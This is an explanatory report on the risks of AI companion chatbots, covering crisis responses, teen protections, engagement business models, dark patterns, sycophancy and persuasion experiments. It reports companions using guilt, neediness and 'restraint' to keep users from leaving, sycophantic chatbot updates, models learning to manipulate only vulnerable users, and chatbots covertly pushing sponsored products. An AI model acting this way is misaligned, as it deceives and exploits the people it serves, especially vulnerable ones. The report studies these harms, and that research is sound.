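Researchers can test how a chatbot behaves without knowing how it affects people. In a 2024 study in the Journal of Consumer Psychology, De Freitas and colleagues sent messages about mental health crises to several commercial companions, which often failed to recognise the distress or respond appropriately. They also found signs of such crises in a small but not negligible share of real users' conversations with two companion apps. Dohnány and colleagues cite later tests in which leading general-purpose models fell short of clinical standards when given text suggesting serious mental illness.

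Those models are now out of date, and companies have since worked on the problem. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm in the company's own test, up from 77% for the previous version. The updated model still failed in about one in eleven of these conversations.

Short tests may also miss the most dangerous conversations. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. Dohnány and colleagues point out that real conversations can go on for days, whereas companies often test with brief, simulated ones. Filters that look for explicit mentions of suicide are poor at detecting a belief that strengthens slightly with every message. The disorganised language of someone in a psychotic episode may be unlike anything in the tests.

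OpenAI has published an estimate of how often crises come up. In October 2025 it calculated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That sounds rare, but Dohnány and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million:

700,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,050,000

About a million people a week have such a conversation with ChatGPT. If the chatbot responded well to 99% of them, it would still fail about 10,000 people every week, so even a small improvement in its responses could matter a great deal. The estimate depends on software that detects the signs, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are so rare. The estimate also includes people in danger whatever the cause, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

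### What is known about children

The deaths of teenagers have shaped the public debate, but little research has examined whether chatbots are more dangerous for teenagers than for adults. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, finds documented cases of harm in both groups. The commission says minors may be more susceptible because of their stage of development, but that the scientific evidence on their use of chatbots is limited. It also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, 28% of them almost daily.

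Bad experiences short of a crisis seem to be fairly common. In the Common Sense Media survey that Robb and Mann analysed, about a third of the teenagers who used companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. That could be anything from an odd remark to a sexual advance, so the figure does not measure harm. Still, sexual conversation is a risk for children even without a crisis, and the case for protecting them from it does not depend on proving later injury.

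In December 2024, after the first lawsuits, Character.AI gave users under 18 a separate model with stricter filters and began notifying users who had been on the app for an hour. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported a much larger step in October 2025. From 25 November, minors could no longer chat with characters, though they could still read old conversations and make videos.

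Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* quotes him calling it "a step in the right direction". The states were less satisfied, objecting in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that the limits are voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them. An account can remain after its owner loses access to chats, so the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors do not show that the ban failed. That figure also excludes any child who gave a false age.

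OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers but added protections. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In early 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, so it could apply stricter settings to those who appear to be under 18. Parental controls help only if the family sets them up, and a teenager can get around them by using another chatbot or opening a second account. Age estimation covers children whose parents haven't set up the controls, but it will mistake some adults for children and some children for adults.

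There is no good evidence yet on whether any of these measures has made children safer. According to JCOTS, commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing and incident reporting, and a fall in complaints to one company could mean that teenagers have moved to another. The ban on chats may also have hurt some of the teenagers it was meant to protect. Some grieved for their characters, and someone already suicidal might be at particular risk after such a loss.

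### Whether the chatbot made the difference

Saying that a chatbot caused a death implies that the person would otherwise have lived. In a single case, the best evidence is a detailed record of how the person's state changed. The case for blaming the chatbot is strong if the person had no plan before the conversations, and the chatbot supplied one and argued against telling anyone. It is weaker if the person had been in danger for years and the chatbot repeatedly urged them to get help. The Raine family and OpenAI disagree about which description fits Adam better.

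Individual cases, however many there are, cannot show how often chatbots cause harm. JCOTS cites a New York Times count of more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use. About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 63,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many would have talked to it beforehand, and some of their transcripts would look terrible. If ChatGPT raised that rate by 1%, about 630 more users would die each year, and lawsuits would be a poor way to detect the increase.

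An equal decrease would be just as hard to detect. The accounts of the thirty students who credited Replika with stopping a suicide attempt are no better evidence than the lawsuits, because nobody knows what the students would have done without it. Their accounts deserve as much weight as those of the bereaved families, but people who were helped have no reason to sue, and surveys miss those who died. Chatbots may well be saving some people and endangering others. Even if the average effect were near zero, that would not excuse a company for failing the people endangered if it could protect them without abandoning those it helps.

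JCOTS finds little evidence of a causal link between design and harm across the population, but still recommends legislation because the worst harms are so severe. That is reasonable for measures that take little away from users, such as stopping chatbots from encouraging someone who is planning suicide. Such encouragement is clearly wrong even without an estimate of how much harm chatbots cause. The case for banning companions for minors depends much more on that estimate, because a ban would also take companions away from teenagers who benefit from them.

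### Data that could supply the numbers

Deaths are too rare to study in an ordinary trial. Detecting a 10% difference in a death rate of 9 per 100,000 would take roughly 18 million people in each group for a year. Researchers would do better to study emergency hospital visits, first episodes of psychosis and suicide attempts, which are more common. With users' consent, a company could link its usage records to health records and check whether people's condition worsened before or after their use increased.

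When a company such as OpenAI develops what it expects to be a safer way of responding to delusional beliefs, it could also introduce the change for randomly chosen users first and have independent researchers compare them with other users some weeks later. This would show whether a chatbot's responses affect how ill people become, without giving anyone a worse chatbot than they already had.

Character.AI's ban on chats for minors created a natural experiment. People just under 18 on 25 November 2025 lost their chats, while those just over 18 kept them, and the two groups should otherwise have been very similar. Comparing their sleep, distress and hospital visits over the following months would provide the best available evidence of how such a ban affects older teenagers, but little evidence of how it affects 13-year-olds. Minors' records will not pass to the platform's new owner, which is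 good for their privacy, but researchers may have to find the former users themselves.

Dohnány and colleagues also want a central system where patients, teachers and therapists could report incidents, like the British "yellow card" scheme for the side effects of medicines. These reports could not show how common incidents are either, but they could reveal a new kind of failure within days of a model's release, long before a family sues.

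## What companies gain by keeping users talking

The lawyers suing OpenAI blame features such as memory, flattery and a humanlike manner. The same features bring people back, so a company that earns money from returning users has a reason to strengthen them. There is good evidence that popular companion apps press users to stay, but much less on whether anyone planned this or whether it makes money in the long run.

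### Subscriptions, purchases and advertising

Companion apps have three main sources of income. Subscribers pay a regular fee for features such as a better model or voice calls. Other users make one-off purchases, usually of a virtual currency that they spend on extra pictures or gifts for the character. Advertisers pay to reach people who use the app for free.

Advertising rewards time most directly. In December 2025, MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie, disclosed its income in a draft document for listing its shares in Hong Kong. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, earned $19.5 million in 2024, of which $14.6 million came from advertising. In the first nine months of 2025, advertising brought in $11.2 million out of $18.8 million. MiniMax mostly earns this money when a user views or clicks on an advertisement, so longer or more frequent visits give it more chances to earn. The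 apps had about 20 million active users in an average month, which makes the advertising income per user very small:

$11,188,000 ÷ 20,051,000 ÷ 9 months ≈ $0.06 a month

At six cents a month, the business needs a huge number of people who keep coming back.

In-app purchases also depend on return visits, because people spend the virtual currency inside the app. Rauh and colleagues point out that such a currency obscures how much real money someone has spent. It can also leave the user with "loose change" that is worthless anywhere else.

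A subscriber pays the same fee whether they talk for three minutes or three hours, but longer conversations cost the company more because the model has to compute every reply. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's consumer apps brought in $38.0 million and cost $36.2 million to provide, mostly for computing. These figures include a video generator, which probably needs more computing per user than a chatbot. A subscription company therefore profits most from someone who is attached enough to renew for years but doesn't talk much. It may still want people to visit often, since a subscriber who has stopped opening the app will probably cancel.

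### How apps answer a goodbye

The interests of user and company conflict most clearly when the user wants to leave. People who use a companion often say goodbye first, as they would to a person. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched real conversations for phrases such as "gtg" and found a farewell in 23% of those with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12% of those on Flourish, a well-being app. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. A farewell gives the app a chance to respond before the user leaves.

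The researchers tested how Flourish and five of the most popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. After four ordinary exchanges, it sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times on each app, 1,200 times in all, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

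Across the five popular apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish produced no manipulative replies. De Freitas says in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that he and his colleagues had expected a much lower number.

"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" sorts manipulative replies to users' goodbyes into six tactics. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or claimed that leaving would hurt the character. Others pressed the user with questions, ignored the goodbye, or described the character physically stopping the user from going.

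The total includes some mild remarks. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as a polite host might by saying "You're leaving already?" Even without the replies that used this tactic, about 246 of the 1,000 would still count as manipulative.

Some of the more alarming replies may have been role-play. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, apps where users write many of the characters. A character written as a possessive vampire may describe grabbing a user's arm even if the company didn't intend it. So the differences between apps may partly reflect which characters they feature.

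An app's source of income does not explain the differences in manipulation well either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies of the five. Replika carried no advertising, but nearly a third of its replies were manipulative. That counts against Eugenia Kuyda's argument that Replika has no need to maximise engagement because it earns its money from subscriptions. Flourish, which had no manipulative replies, sold no premium add-ons and is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose. It shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but we can't tell from one app designed for mental health whether profit explains the difference.

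### What the replies achieve

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a prepared goodbye and received either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. They could then click a button to finish or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, from an imaginary app and rated how much they would want to stop using it.

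| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after the goodbye | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Something to miss: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure: "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
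| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |

(Ignoring the goodbye made up another 3% of the replies in the apps, but the researchers did not test it in the experiments. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly farewell did. The most effective reply promised "one more thing", which works by arousing curiosity. News reports described its effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement. In absolute terms, people sent about three more messages of roughly five words each and stayed 82 seconds longer. Some of this was inevitable, because people had to reply to find out what the "one more thing" was. Nobody has tested whether the tactic still works when people encounter it repeatedly.

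People seem to have stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. In a follow-up with 1,160 Americans, those who received the curiosity hook were much more curious than those who received a friendly farewell, at 68 points out of 100 compared with 51, but both groups expected to enjoy continuing the conversation about equally, at around 57 points. In the first experiment, anger was linked to sending more messages but not to staying longer, which suggests that people wrote back briefly to protest. These links are weaker evidence than the effects of the replies, because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not the emotions.

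The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite. One participant whom the chatbot had "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST", and another told the needy version of the chatbot that it was about to stop existing.

Guilt had no detectable effect, but the participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes, so the result is weak evidence about people who have had the same companion for two years. The researchers acknowledge that guilt might work better after much longer or more intimate conversations. The curiosity hook does not seem to depend on attachment, since it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

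### Paywalls, rewards and relationship levels

Companies can also put pressure on users through buttons, prices and rewards. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin used Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, from creating an account to cancelling a subscription. Two researchers then annotated recordings of each app for dark patterns, which they defined as interfaces that manipulate information or choices for the designer's benefit and at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended this. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed by Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, defines dark patterns more broadly as any interaction that nudges users in the company's interest, which would include most advertising.

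The Dublin team found 87 cases in which an app gave false, unclear or late information, 100 in which it skewed or restricted users' choices, and 89 other dark patterns. For example, Paradot tells users that their companion is forming memories, then shows a subscription offer when they try to read those memories. Linky gives a daily reward on its subscription page, so users are likely to see the offer every day. In just over half of the 100 cases, the app made one option more prominent than another, typically with a large "subscribe" button and a small "X" to decline. All five apps sold a virtual currency, and HiWaifu played a full-screen advertisement every time the user opened a chat.

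Many mobile games use the same methods. The researchers did not compare companions with other kinds of app, so their counts cannot show that companions are worse. An app with more screens has more places for a dark pattern to appear, which may be why Replika had 50 cases in the first two categories and Paradot had 31.

Unlike most games, companion apps can use the relationship itself to sell things. Replika, Linky and Paradot assign a level to the user's relationship with a character, which rises with certain actions and unlocks features such as greater "intimacy". All three also give users virtual currency for opening the app each day. Replika shows the companion in the background of its subscription pages, and the companion appears pleased when the user buys it something.

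The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's asked why they wanted to cancel "our chats", while HiWaifu's sounded slightly hurt but walked away. These are single replies and may not be typical. The levels and daily rewards are stronger evidence of intent, because someone at the company had to decide to build them.

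### How training produces flattery without a plan

Preference training can make a chatbot's replies warmer and more flattering than anyone intended. In the usual method, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. The company then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

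This process can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose people choose between a plain reply and an equally accurate but flattering one, and prefer the flattering one 55% of the time. In the standard method, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20

In theory, training then multiplies the chatbot's odds of flattering by e^(0.20/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05, the odds increase about 55-fold. A chatbot that used to flatter people half the time would do it 98% of the time, even though the people who compared the replies were almost evenly split. Real training only approximates this result, but it also makes flattery more likely.

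People who rate replies tend to judge them immediately, but in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth became less appealing with use. A company that relies on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much its users want warmth. This may help explain why models have grown warmer from year to year.

In 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, a form of sycophancy. A year later Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading assistants. They also examined the human ratings used to train such systems and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched their views, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

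Training can also reward engagement directly. In 2023 the developers of Chai described a reward model that learned from signs such as whether users kept talking, and then chose among several possible replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, it made conversations up to 70% longer. Two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes among the five popular apps. Its methods may have changed since 2023, but the low rate suggests that a chatbot can be trained to prolong conversations without becoming manipulative when users try to leave.

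More worryingly, a model may learn to manipulate only susceptible users. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that looked only at average results could easily miss this.

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. Within days, users were posting examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites the update as an example of a chatbot validating harmful or delusional statements.

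OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Together with other changes, this had weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. By this account, nobody set out to make ChatGPT flatter people, but the company still bears responsibility because it chose to release the update despite the testers' doubts.

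DarkBench, a benchmark published in 2025, uses prompts designed to bring out six dark patterns in chatbots, including sycophancy, attempts to befriend the user and bias towards the developer's own products. It detected dark patterns in roughly half of its conversations with 14 models, with sycophancy the rarest at 13%. Ordinary users may see these patterns less often, since the prompts were meant to provoke them and other language models judged the replies. The models tested are also old by now. A newer benchmark, ImpactBench, simulates longer conversations and tries to measure their effects on the person as well as what the chatbot says. Those effects matter more, but a simulated person may not react as a real one would.

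### Whether manipulation is bad for business

A company could argue that it has no reason to manipulate people because they would leave. The study with the imaginary app partly supports this. A needy reply raised the wish to quit from 46 to 70 points, and one that tried to restrain the user raised it to 74. Both made people more inclined to warn others about the app. But the curiosity hook, which kept people talking the most, did not significantly change the wish to quit, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Participants also read only a single exchange, and may not behave as they said they would.

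A company that acted on these results would stop using the pleas but continue using the hook. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that companies should seriously consider whether to keep using such tactics, or at least consider "maybe only using some of them". In his interview with Karpas, he said that tactics people do not recognise as manipulative may be especially harmful, and that regulators may need to decide which tactics are acceptable.

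Users can punish manipulation only if they notice it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), the summary of a talk, reports that curiosity influences people less when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. But few people seem to notice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used scripted dark patterns, and four in five flagged none of them. Participants overall flagged only 4% of the sycophantic replies, and followed the chatbot's recommendation in 77% of those cases. The study had no version without dark patterns, so we can't tell how much of this compliance was due to flattery. When a separate program warned people at the moment a dark pattern appeared, they followed 54% of the chatbot's recommendations overall, compared with 72% without warnings.

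Whether manipulation is profitable also depends on how the company earns its money. If a user brings in r dollars a month and has a probability c of leaving each month, the company can expect to earn r ÷ c from that user in total. With a 20% chance of leaving, that is five months' income. Now suppose a tactic increases advertising income by 10% but also makes people more likely to leave:

- if the chance of leaving rises to 21%, the company earns 1.1r ÷ 0.21 ≈ 5.2r, so the tactic pays
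- if it rises to 23%, the company earns 1.1r ÷ 0.23 ≈ 4.8r, so the tactic loses money

A company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra from longer conversations, so any tactic that makes users more likely to cancel loses it money. The claim that manipulation is bad for business is therefore more convincing for subscription apps than for apps that rely on advertising. The claim is also weaker for apps whose users tend to leave soon anyway, because the company has less future income to lose. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have long sessions but lose many of their users over time.

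OpenAI's experience suggests that users can push a company to make its chatbot either more or less ingratiating. Public ridicule helped persuade it to withdraw a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. But when it replaced GPT-4o that August, users, many of whom missed the model's warmth, protested until the company brought it back. A company that makes its chatbot less ingratiating may therefore lose customers.

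### Records that would show whether anyone planned it

De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the manipulative goodbyes come from companies' instructions, from training or from something else. Their figures suggest that the companies did not plan them carefully. A company that had designed its replies to keep people talking would presumably have relied on the curiosity hook, but that accounted for only 16% of the manipulative replies. Needy and restraining replies, which made people want to quit, were about twice as common. The models may have been imitating fiction, where characters plead with someone who is leaving or block the way. But companies may not know which replies work best, and pleas may work better on users who are already attached.

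Companies' internal records could settle where the pleas come from. Engineers could first delete any line in the app's hidden instructions that tells the model to keep the user engaged. If the pleas stopped, the company would have caused them by design. If they continued, researchers could send the same thousand goodbyes to copies of the model from before and after preference training. A large increase in pleas after training would show that the model had learned the tactic from the company's training. If the pleas were already common before it, they probably came from the writing the model first learned from. Running the same model with a neutral character and then with the popular user-written ones would show how much the characters contribute.

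The company's records of its experiments would be just as important. Technology companies routinely test different versions of a product on different users. The records should show whether anyone compared ways of answering a goodbye, and whether they judged them by the length of the conversation or by how users felt a month later. If managers kept the pleas because they kept people talking, it would hardly matter that a model had generated them. Outside researchers cannot see such records, but a court or regulator could order a company to hand them over.

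A company could test how much its revenue depends on the pleas and hooks its companion uses when people say goodbye. For a year, it could filter them out for a randomly chosen half of its users, then compare how much the two halves spent and how many people left. If the difference was small, the company would have little reason to keep the tactics. If it was large, few companies would give them up voluntarily, and the case for a legal ban would be stronger.

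## Whether a trusted chatbot can change minds and purchases

A company that keeps users talking can also try to change what they buy or believe. A companion might succeed because the model argues well, because the app knows a lot about the user, or because the user has grown attached to the character. Chatbots argue very well even with people who have no prior relationship with them. In the largest experiments, personal data about the user has made them only slightly more persuasive. Experiments that isolate the effect of attachment are hard to find, although much of the worry about companions depends on that effect.

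### How persuasive chatbots are as strangers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading chatbots with human persuaders who ranged from ordinary online workers to world debating champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

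The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The 56 debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
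|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. A companion that sends short, affectionate texts would therefore lose much of what makes these models persuasive.

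*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on behaviour can be unrelated to effects on attitudes. They therefore tested donations separately. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

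Most of the change in opinion wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

These results reflect recent models. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment in which an older chatbot did no better than a campaign video of a minute or less. But in both studies, the persuader was a stranger to the audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so their findings may not carry over to a persuader the audience already trusts.

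### Hidden influence over several weeks

A companion could also mention a view now and then instead of arguing openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with an assistant they built to resemble ChatGPT. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions. For the next eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

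The hidden arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden arguments had a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers chose basic income because it relates to jobs and money, and they later added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even so, the assistant raised it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to hidden persuasion never encountered it. Being in this group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives a rough estimate for those who actually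 heard an argument:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the hidden arguments must also have been weak. They typically took up 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose usual topics gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments but did not change their minds any more than others did.

The hidden arguments also had a drawback for the company, because they made participants slightly more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

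The trial is reassuring about a company that secretly instructs an assistant to promote one political idea, but less reassuring about companions. People tell a companion about their bodies, money and quarrels, so it would have far more chances to recommend a diet plan or discourage a friendship. A character can also hold opinions and argue for them openly, and open argument was what worked in this trial. A user who is fond of the character may be more willing to listen to its arguments than a voter is to discuss basic income with an assistant.

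### What personal data adds

The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate a social or political question for ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants moved towards their opponent's side were 81% higher with GPT-4 that had these facts than with a human who didn't. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts either, the odds were 22% higher than with a human, a difference that could be due to chance.

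The 81% combines the effect of GPT-4's skill with that of the data. To isolate the data, one has to compare GPT-4 with and without it:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49

The facts appeared to raise the odds by about 49%, but the margin of error ran from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The original article called this difference statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) acknowledged a calculation error and withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction*.

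Much larger experiments suggest that the benefit of personalisation is small. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people across 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Personalisation had a smaller effect than either.

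The two studies do not really conflict. The debate study had only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information, so its estimate is compatible with either a small or a large benefit. A study with tens of thousands of people is large enough to distinguish the two. A small benefit is also plausible because, if AI persuades mainly by supplying many facts, knowing that someone is 34 and has a degree hardly helps it choose which facts to use.

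Richer personal data might make a chatbot more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, from 2024, found that ChatGPT could write effective messages matched to people's personality or moral values, including for consumer marketing. A companion may have much more information about its user, such as what she is ashamed of and when she feels worst, but none of these experiments gave a chatbot information of that kind.

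A chatbot's memory may matter partly because it leads people to reveal more about themselves. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. For some, the chatbot remembered earlier sessions; for others, it knew their answers to a long questionnaire; and for the rest, it had no personal information. Neither kind of personalisation made people feel closer to the chatbot, and at first both made them less willing to take its advice than people whose chatbot had no personal information. But people revealed more personal details each day, and the increase was fastest with the chatbot that remembered earlier sessions.

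### What a bond adds

To find out what a bond adds, researchers would need to vary a chatbot's warmth, or how long someone has known it, and then measure persuasion or spending. In the closest test, *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain to judge a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier. An assistant then gave everyone the same arguments against the experts. Some versions added praise and emojis, and some explained the arguments through the participant's job or hobbies.

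The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only personal references made it lower confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale. With both, it was roughly as persuasive as the plain version. With every version, more than half of the people who had first approved the budget then rejected it. However, compliments and emojis in a single conversation are closer to a salesman's excessive friendliness than to friendship. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) also describes earlier findings on warm chatbots as mixed.

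Longer studies have found weak hints of an effect. Over five days, Akbulut and colleagues found that people felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to follow its advice. But they also came to find it more competent and useful, which could explain their greater willingness without any bond. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm model raised reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, by less than 3 points out of 100 compared with a cold one. Comfort with sharing personal information rose by about as much. The researchers did not test whether the warm model could change participants' opinions or get them to spend money.

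In the trial of hidden arguments, participants who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who had not, but Velez and colleagues could not rule out chance. Average trust rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the first month, so probably few participants felt anything like attachment.

The most alarming result comes from a very small study of romance scams, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, one of whom was a chatbot. Each partner then asked them to install a harmless app. The chatbot persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human partner 18% (about four). Participants also reported more emotional trust in the chatbot. But everyone had a week of conversation before the request, so we can't tell how much the relationship contributed.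 The comparison is also imperfect because the two partners recommended different apps.

Attachment to a chatbot may add little to its influence when people would take the same advice from a stranger. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation. Attachment could matter more for requests that people would refuse from a stranger, such as lending money or no longer seeing a friend.

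Attachment could also matter without making any single argument more convincing. Someone attached to a companion talks to it more often and tells it more, which gives it more chances to persuade. Such chances were scarce in the trial of hidden arguments. The effect of one conversation also fades within months, so a companion that can return to the subject every week has an advantage. Both points are inferences from studies of strangers and assistants, and neither has been tested directly.

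### Advertising and hidden sales goals

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT with some American adults. It promised to keep the ads separate from ChatGPT's answers and not to sell conversations to advertisers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) note in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that the industry had earlier called such advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

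An experiment with 2,012 frequent readers shows why it matters whether advertisements stay separate from a chatbot's answers. Participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". When a search engine put sponsored books near the top, 22% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot only listed them first, 27% did, which was not significantly higher. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade people, 61% chose a sponsored book, and a "Sponsored" label lowered this only to 56%. When it was instructed to hide its aim, 41% still chose one, and only 15% of participants in that group noticed any bias.

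People's choice of a free book is fairly easy to influence. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, about a third kept it, and the share did not differ significantly between the groups. The chatbot therefore changed which book people chose without making them value it more. But an advertiser competing with similar products only needs to change which one people choose.

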